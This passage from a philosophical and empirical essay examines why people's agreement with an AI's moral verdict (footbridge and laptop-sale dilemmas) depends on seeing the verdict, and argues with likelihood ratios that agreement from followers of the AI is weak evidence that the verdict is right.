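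In the study by Venerina and colleagues, people's written answers almost always matched their spoken ones when the AI justified its answer, and even more often when it gave no justification (only 0.8% differed). So people evidently weren't saying one thing in front of the AI and writing another. But the researchers collected the written answers too, so anyone hoping to please them had no reason to write something different. The answers without justification may also have influenced people so little that they had almost no changes to reverse in writing.

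Self-reports count slightly against this explanation. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, most participants said the AI had not affected their answer, and they rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change. People trying to help the researchers show that advice works would be more likely to say the opposite, though some may have guessed that the researchers admired independence. A wish to please is unlikely to explain the large shifts in the footbridge case, but nobody has ruled it out for smaller effects like those in the laptop case.

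### A reason missing from the text

If the reasons-only text leaves out the consideration that decided the verdict, people may agree when shown the verdict only because it brings that consideration to mind. This omission is a fault in the materials, and the result is not evidence about whether people defer.

Stanley (2019) found that drawing attention to harm that could have happened, but didn't, made people judge taboo violations more harshly. A text on those cases that left out this one consideration could have made it look as if reasons had no effect. To check for this problem, researchers can add the missing consideration and run the reasons-only condition again. If agreement rises and leakage doesn't, the first result was misleading.

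It can be hard to tell whether readers lacked a reason or had trouble weighing the ones they had, because a plain list of considerations always leaves out how they balance. "An extra $100 is easier to replace than the uncle's trust" is an argument about the balance that readers can assess, while "The uncle's trust matters more" only states how the AI weighed the two. If the first sentence changes people's minds, the original text was incomplete, but if only the second does, they are relying on the AI to do the weighing.

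Even a complete text may be too short to change people's views. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compared a moral philosophy course with other courses and found that the philosophy course changed people's moral views. A course gives people far more time with an argument than four sentences do, so a researcher who finds that a short list of reasons changes nothing can't conclude that longer exposure to those reasons would also change nothing.

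### Choosing among the explanations

The table shows what each explanation implies for the effect of the verdict on people who already have the reasons (B − R). "Gain" in the transfer column means people who saw the verdict apply the reason to new cases better than people who saw only the reasons.

| Explanation | More credible source | Harder dilemma | Verdict swap | Transfer cases | Private or delayed answers |
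|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the source | Larger effect | Little change | Followed as readily | No gain | Same in private, may fade |
| Good enough | Little change | Little change | Followed as readily unless obviously faulty | No gain | Same in private, may fade |
| Relief | Little change | Larger if more painful | Followed as readily | No gain | Same in private, may fade |
| Difficulty in weighing | Larger effect | Larger if harder to balance | Followed as readily | No gain | Same in private, may fade |
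| Insight | Little change | Larger if the argument is hard to see | Followed less if the reasons fit it worse | Gain | Same in private, lasts |
| Judging reasons by the verdict | Depends on why people accept the verdict | Depends on why people accept the verdict | Followed as readily, and ratings of the reasons change sides | No gain | Same in private, may last |
| Pleasing the experimenter | Little change | Little change | Followed as readily | No gain | Smaller |
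| Missing reason | Little change | Little change | Followed less | Gain if the verdict brings the reason to mind | Same in private, lasts |

These are tendencies, and different explanations can be true of different people in the same study. A delayed answer is the least decisive check, since people can remember a verdict after forgetting a good argument for it.

Suppose the researcher who found 40% agreement unaided, 41% with the reasons and 62% with both also finds 60% with the verdict alone. The first two groups have 1,700 people each, so the result meets the rule for verdict-dependence. The researcher then runs the checks with new groups of 780 people. Except in the last row, every figure is the percentage who choose the uncle.

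| Version | Reasons-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 62 |
| AI with a good record | 41 | 66 |
| AI with a poor record | 41 | 58 |
| More painful choice | 40 | 60 |
| Fewer considerations | 40 | 49 |
| Opposite verdict | 41 | 27 |
| Anonymous answers | 41 | 61 |
| Argument about the balance added | 43 | 63 |
| Promised bicycle, choosing the stranger | 61 | 60 |

Anonymity hardly changes the effect of the verdict, so participants weren't just pleasing the researcher. Making the choice more painful doesn't increase the effect either, which counts against relief as the explanation. Adding the argument about replacing the uncle's trust raises reasons-only agreement by just two points, so its absence doesn't explain why people agree less without the verdict.

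When the verdict was swapped, people followed both versions about equally readily. The verdict for the uncle moved opinion by 21 points and the verdict for the stranger by 14, but 59 in every 100 people didn't already agree with the first, compared with 41 for the second. The shifts were therefore 36% and 34% of the people who could be won over, so the larger shift for the uncle mostly reflects how many people were left to persuade, not reasons that fitted his side better. If insight had produced most of the agreement, the better-supported verdict should have won over a larger share, and people who saw it should have applied the reason more often to the promised bicycle, but neither happened.

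Trust plays some part, because the AI's record makes a difference of 8 points (95% interval about 3 to 13). But even an AI with a poor record moves people by 17 points. The most informative result is that the verdict adds 9 points instead of 21 in the version with fewer considerations, which mentions only the promise and the $100. That difference of 12 points (95% interval about 6 to 18) is unlikely to be due to chance.

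More than half of the effect probably came from people who used the AI to balance considerations they found hard to weigh. They do seem to have taken the considerations in, since the reasons-only group's written explanations mentioned far more often than the unaided group's that the uncle may have stopped looking for a laptop. It also makes sense that people who needed help with the weighing cared about the AI's record. The 9 points that the verdict still added in the simpler version, where there was little to weigh, look more like people accepting an answer that seemed good enough. If the verdict had still added 21 points there, this would have been the better explanation for nearly all of the effect.

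## What agreement that depends on the verdict is worth as evidence

Even if the people in that invented study did nothing wrong by letting the AI do their weighing for them, their agreement may not be a reason to think that the seller should keep the promise. Similarly, a patient who takes a pill on a good doctor's word does nothing wrong, but the patient's willingness to take it isn't evidence that the pill works.

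### The case against moral deference

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses "pure moral testimony", a moral claim given without reasons, such as a verdict-only text. Hills accepts that people can gain knowledge by trusting such a claim, but argues that they don't gain moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the seller should choose the uncle can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also infer the conclusion from the reason and the reason from the conclusion, both here and in similar cases. These abilities take practice, so an adviser can't teach them in a sentence.

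Two of them match tests described earlier. The reasons-only condition requires participants to get from the reason to the conclusion, and the promised-bicycle case requires the same step in a similar situation. People who agree only after seeing the verdict have failed the first test, though some may pass the second.

For Hills, understanding matters because acting well takes more than doing the right thing. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to acts rightly, but his action has no moral worth because the reasons that make it right played no part in his choice. Likewise, if the uncle should get the laptop, Tom does the right thing by following the AI but deserves less credit than Ruth. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that this account of understanding is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience.

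Howell thinks the problem lies in the person's character. Virtue requires feelings, motives and intuitions that fit one's moral beliefs, and another person's word doesn't supply them. Someone who learns from a trusted friend that giving to the needy is right may believe it and still feel no urge to give. Howell also describes a man with amnesia who discovers what he used to think his wife's name was, and who should believe it. But if the man has forgotten his values too and discovers that he used to think abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to adopt the belief on that basis, although he has no reason to suspect his earlier self of lying.

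Hills replies that a gut feeling can be just as cut off from a person's other beliefs, and that trusting a reliable person may be a first step towards a better-integrated view. Howell also finds deference most troubling when people adopt a value they didn't hold before. It is less troubling when they rely on somebody to apply values they already have, as most of the followers in the invented study seem to have done.

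Sarah McGrath's doubts are more practical. In *Sarah McGrath*, an interview with Pierson and Gibert, she says that moral deference is in principle no more problematic than deference to a physicist, and can give us knowledge in the same way. The special difficulty is finding someone who deserves it. If two people are looking out of the same window, it would be odd for one to take the other's word about the weather, and we often seem to be in that position on moral matters. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* similarly argues that moral deference seems suspicious because it looks like deference to an equal.

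Howell explains that the lack of an answer key creates a dilemma, because anyone able to check a moral adviser's record doesn't need the adviser. Howell thinks we can escape it by checking an adviser on questions we are able to judge and then trusting them on others, or by taking other people's word that the adviser is good. With an AI, the second option works only if those people judged its advice for themselves, because approval that comes from deferring to the AI isn't evidence that the advice is good.

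### The case for moral deference

Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that peculiar examples have given moral deference a bad name. In one, a man on a lakeshore phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child. Sliwa thinks this disturbs us because the man doesn't already know the answer.

More ordinary cases seem harmless. An engaged couple ask a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer of their two families. A girl asks for advice because she can't tell whether her friends are teasing or bullying a new classmate. Sliwa gives two good reasons for asking. Self-interest or loyalty may be distorting our judgment, and some people are better at recognising unfairness, as some doctors are better at reading X-rays. The first reason applies to the laptop case, because a seller who stands to gain $100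 is badly placed to judge how much a promise matters.

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, goes further and argues that deference can be a duty because, other things being equal, we ought to minimise our risk of acting wrongly. Suppose the seller judges cases like this correctly 60% of the time and an adviser does so 80% of the time. If the seller insists on thinking it through alone, the risk of a wrong decision doubles from 20% to 40%, and the uncle may be the one who suffers.

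*Moral Deference*, an abstract of this argument, also tries to explain why deference still feels wrong. Part of its explanation is that moral emotions respond to particular things that are good or bad, not to rightness in the abstract. A decent seller minds disappointing the uncle, but a verdict without reasons gives that feeling nothing to respond to.

In *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs*, Reisner and Van Weelden (2015) use a story to pose a similar challenge. Gillian runs aground on an island at war, where she will face one moral decision after another with no time to think. She can carry a device that displays the beliefs of a moral expert, who is more likely than she is to be right, or she can take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning. Anyone who recommends the pill has to explain why Gillian should think for herself if it means making more mistakes.

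The two sides are closer than these examples suggest. Hills wrote in 2009 that we have "strong reasons neither to trust moral testimony nor to defer to moral experts" (quoted in Fletcher's *Moral Testimony*, 2016), but concedes in the later article that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that relying on testimony isn't necessarily bad, even if it is less than ideal.

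Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* offers what seems the best compromise by distinguishing between forming a belief and keeping it. If you tell me that hunting arctic foxes to extinction is wrong, I may reasonably take your word for it today. If your word is still my only ground in 20 years, I have failed to make the belief my own. I could rely on your word that long for a non-moral fact, such as how the foxes mate, without any such failure.

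On this view, someone who follows an AI's advice about a laptop does nothing wrong if they have good reason to think it judges such cases better than they do. Enoch's argument depends on the same condition. Whether anyone has such a reason is a question about evidence, and the ethical debate doesn't settle it. Hills and Howell accept that we can learn moral truths from other people. Reisner and Van Weelden argue that critics who accept that moral experts exist, but deny that we have reason to believe them, must be relying on reasons for belief that go against the evidence.

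The footbridge experiment bears on one factual claim in the debate. Fletcher suggests that people very rarely form a moral judgment solely because somebody told them to. In line with this, Andow (2019) found in *Why don't we trust moral testimony?* that people regard testimony about moral matters differently from testimony about plain facts. Yet in the footbridge case, reversing a recommendation that came without reasons changed the answers of more than half of the participants. Unless most of them quickly thought of their own reasons, this kind of deference is common, at least in surveys.

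### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose Tom already leans towards the stranger when he reads that the AI favours the uncle. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's belief should replace one's own reasons, not just be added to them. Jennifer Lackey disagrees and treats an expert's opinion as one more piece of evidence to weigh.

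The main argument for replacing one's own reasons with the AI's verdict is accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time and Tom 60%, then whenever Tom overrules it, he trusts the worse judge over the better one. Lackey objects that people who have set aside their own reasons can't recognise a monstrous verdict. If a trusted pastor announces that abusing children is permissible, the congregation should conclude that the pastor is wrong, and they need their own reasons to do so.

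Weighing can accommodate both points. The AI's record gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of its verdict, and Tom's gives odds of 1.5 to 1 against it. If their errors are independent, the combined odds are 9 ÷ 1.5, or 6 to 1, so Tom should still follow the AI, but with about 86% confidence instead of 90%. On an outrageous verdict, Tom might justifiably be 99% sure that the AI is wrong, and his odds of 99 to 1 would outweigh its 9 to 1. Weighing therefore seems a better policy than replacement, which gives the same advice in both cases.

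In the combined condition, giving weight to both the verdict and the reasons can look like counting the same evidence twice, because the AI supposedly based its verdict on those reasons. Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, asks how many pieces of evidence a rational person has after making a judgment from some evidence. The judgment and the original evidence might both count, or only the evidence might, or only the judgment.

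Weatherson rejects the last answer because two equally good judges who disagree still have their shared evidence, which may favour one side. On that answer, they would have only their conflicting judgments, which cancel out.

Weatherson mainly discusses what people should make of their own judgments, but the same answers can apply to someone reading an AI's advice. A reader learns nothing more from the verdict if they can already see exactly what the four points about the laptop support, but otherwise they learn which conclusion another judge thinks the points support. So the verdict can reasonably influence people who have already read the reasons, provided they have grounds to think the AI is good at weighing them.

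### The likelihood ratio

To find out whether people's agreement supports the verdict, we need to compare how often they would agree with a right verdict and with a wrong one. The likelihood ratio does this:

likelihood ratio = P(agreement if the verdict is right) ÷ P(agreement if the verdict is wrong)

The new odds that the verdict is right are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however many people agreed.

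We don't need to know which verdict on the footbridge dilemma is right if we test people's agreement with both. Assuming exactly one is right, we can calculate the ratio of agreement with the right verdict to agreement with the wrong one for each possibility. In the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 78% of participants agreed with the moral advisor's unexplained advice to push, and 81% agreed with its unexplained advice not to.

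- If pushing is right, the ratio is 0.78 ÷ 0.81, or 0.96.
- If pushing is wrong, the ratio is 0.81 ÷ 0.78, or 1.04.

Learning that a participant agreed with the verdict would move an undecided person from 50% to 49% or 51%. For ChatGPT's unexplained advice, both rates of agreement were 77%, so the ratio is 1. With about 144 people in each of the moral advisor's groups, the 95% interval for the first ratio runs from about 0.86 to 1.08. Even a ratio of 0.86 would move an undecided person only to 46%.

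Agreement could still be uninformative if the ratio were further from 1. In the invented laptop study, 62% agreed with the verdict for the uncle and 73% with the verdict for the stranger, a ratio of 0.85 or 1.18. This gap comes from people's unaided answers, which split 40% to 60% and so give the same information more strongly, with a ratio of 0.67 or 1.5. The gap counts as evidence for the stranger only if we also assume that unaided opinion tends towards the right answer.

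### Why a thousand followers add up to one opinion

Large numbers don't make up for a weak likelihood ratio when people are following the AI. We can multiply the ratios from different people's answers only if each answer depends on the truth by a separate route, and followers all get their answers from the AI. If a thousand people agreed independently, each with a ratio of 1.04, the combined ratio would be about 10¹⁷, and the verdict would be practically certain.

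Weatherson illustrates the underlying idea with a detective. A suspect's fingerprints are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was at the scene of the crime. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there when it happened, the fingerprints add nothing. In the same way, a follower's agreement is evidence of what the AI concluded, and once we know that, it tells us nothing more about who should get the laptop:

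P(verdict right, given the verdict and a follower's agreement) = P(verdict right, given the verdict)

If the AI is right about such cases 70% of the time, its verdict has a 70% chance of being right before anyone follows it, and the same chance after one person or a thousand people do.

Now suppose that ten people judge the case without seeing the verdict. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. If eight of them side with the AI and two don't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5⁸ ÷ 1.5², or about 11. The odds that the verdict is right rise from 7:3 to about 27:1, a 96% chance, whereas agreement from a thousand people who simply followed the AI would have left the chance at 70%.

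Real groups contain both followers and people who judge for themselves. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 60% for those who judge for themselves.

| Share who follow the AI | Agree if it is right | Agree if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 1.50 |
| Half | 80% | 70% | 1.14 |
| Nine in ten | 96% | 94% | 1.02 |

As a larger share of people follow the AI's verdict, agreement becomes more common and less informative. The remaining information comes only from people who didn't follow the verdict, and the easiest way to get it is to ask people what they think before they see the verdict.

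### Agreement reached from reasons alone

Agreement in the reasons-only condition seems like better evidence because people can't copy a verdict they have neither seen nor guessed, but it still depends on which reasons somebody chose to show them. Suppose an AI lists a dozen true considerations about the laptop, six for each buyer. A text with four of the points for the uncle raises support for him from 40% to 60%, and a text with four of the points for the stranger lowers it from 40% to 22%. Whichever sale is right, one of the texts has persuaded some people of the wrong answer, even though it contains no false statements and no verdict.

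Language models can easily make selections like these, as GPT-4o did when it argued for both the uncle and the stranger. In an article from the University of Southern Denmark (2023), Andreas Ostermaier, one of the researchers behind the footbridge experiment, recommends that users who have heard the pros from ChatGPT also ask it for the cons. A researcher can similarly have one person who favours the uncle and another who favours the stranger each choose the points for their own side.

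Even a fair selection of reasons supports the verdict only if reasons for right answers persuade people more often than reasons for wrong ones. We can check this in logic. The argument about who is married persuaded 21 of 50 people when it was sound and 1 of 26 when it wasn't, a ratio of about 11. That ratio depends heavily on the one person persuaded by the unsound argument, so the true figure could be much lower, but sound arguments clearly had an advantage.

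Nobody has a comparable figure for moral arguments, because calculating one would require knowing the correct answers, so the evidence has to be indirect. Participants who turned against advice about sentient laptops could evidently tell terrible reasons from respectable ones. If people also stopped siding with the uncle once he had cancelled the deal, we would know that they notice when a respectable reason no longer applies.

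Results like these would make it plausible that the ratio exceeds 1 on easy cases. On hard cases, a shared prejudice could push it below 1. An audience of slaveholders would probably have found bad arguments for slavery more convincing than good arguments against it, so their agreement with a verdict on slavery would have been evidence that the verdict was wrong.

People who read the same reasons are not fully independent either. If the four points leave out something decisive, everyone who relies on them may make the same mistake. Agreement among a thousand people persuaded by one text can be stronger evidence than one person's opinion, but it is much weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people who each thought of the reasons themselves.

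### If there is no moral truth

The likelihood ratio, as used so far, requires that a moral verdict can be right or wrong. Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths, but most can keep the calculation if they replace truth with another standard.

One such standard comes from Gillian's island. The pill would give her beliefs that follow from her own deepest moral views and that she would reach anyway if she had time to deliberate. Reisner and Van Weelden contrast these beliefs with an expert's, but an anti-realist can use them as the standard for a right verdict. "The verdict is right" then means "this person would accept the verdict after thinking it through in the light of their own values". Agreement is evidence that the verdict is right in this sense if people who would accept it on reflection are more likely to agree with it now than people who would reject it.

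A researcher could estimate this version of the ratio. Suppose one group reads only the AI's reasons, chooses between the uncle and the stranger, and later spends two hours discussing both sides of the laptop case without hearing the verdict. Of those who end up favouring the uncle, 70% had chosen him at first, as had 40% of those who end up favouring the stranger, so the ratio is 1.75. In another group, whose members first saw only a verdict for the uncle, the figures are 80% and 75%, and the ratio is 1.07. Agreement with the reasons would then be some evidence of people's considered views, but agreement with the bare verdict would be very weak evidence. Participants' first answers might influence the discussion, so both ratios could be too high.

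If the right answer depends on each person's values, agreement from 70% of people can't show that the verdict is right for the other 30%.

Other anti-realists don't relativise morality to each person's values. Allan Gibbard thinks that moral judgments express the norms we accept rather than describe facts. As Sliwa points out, he still holds that under the right conditions I should give weight to the fact that someone else "finds a norm independently credible". Followers don't find the norm credible independently, so their agreement carries no more weight on this view than it does for a realist.

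The ratio is not useful to someone who rejects every standard of this kind. But Hills argues that a person who thinks there is no moral truth or justified moral belief should not make moral judgments at all, and in that case there is no verdict to support.

### What could earn trust instead

Agreement that depends on the verdict doesn't count against the verdict, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. In an interview with Pierson and Gibert, McGrath gives the example of a physicist who might tell a lecture audience that there is really no up or down. The audience accepts the physicist's word, even though it seems obvious to them that there is. Their deference isn't evidence that the physicist is wrong.

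If the reasons persuade no one by themselves, that could count slightly against the verdict. If equally good summaries of the reasons persuade people 40% of the time when the verdict is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, a failure to persuade has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 70, or 0.86. But this evidence comes from the reasons-only group, and the people who later followed the verdict don't change it.

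An AI could earn trust in other ways. People could judge a range of cases before seeing its verdicts, which would provide the independent record that Howell's first way out requires. Researchers could also check the factual claims it relies on. *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority* observes that when we trust technical experts, we assume that somebody can check their claims against evidence. Some of the claims in moral advice can be checked this way too. For example, if an AI keeps predicting that disappointed uncles will understand, researchers can ask the uncles whether they did. A good record on such predictions would be a reason to trust the AI's verdicts where they depend on them, but not to trust how it weighs a promise against $100.

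Someone with evidence like this may reasonably follow the AI's verdict on the laptop, even if its reasons alone would have left them undecided. But they can't count it as further evidence that most people agreed after seeing the verdict, because about as many would have agreed with the opposite verdict.
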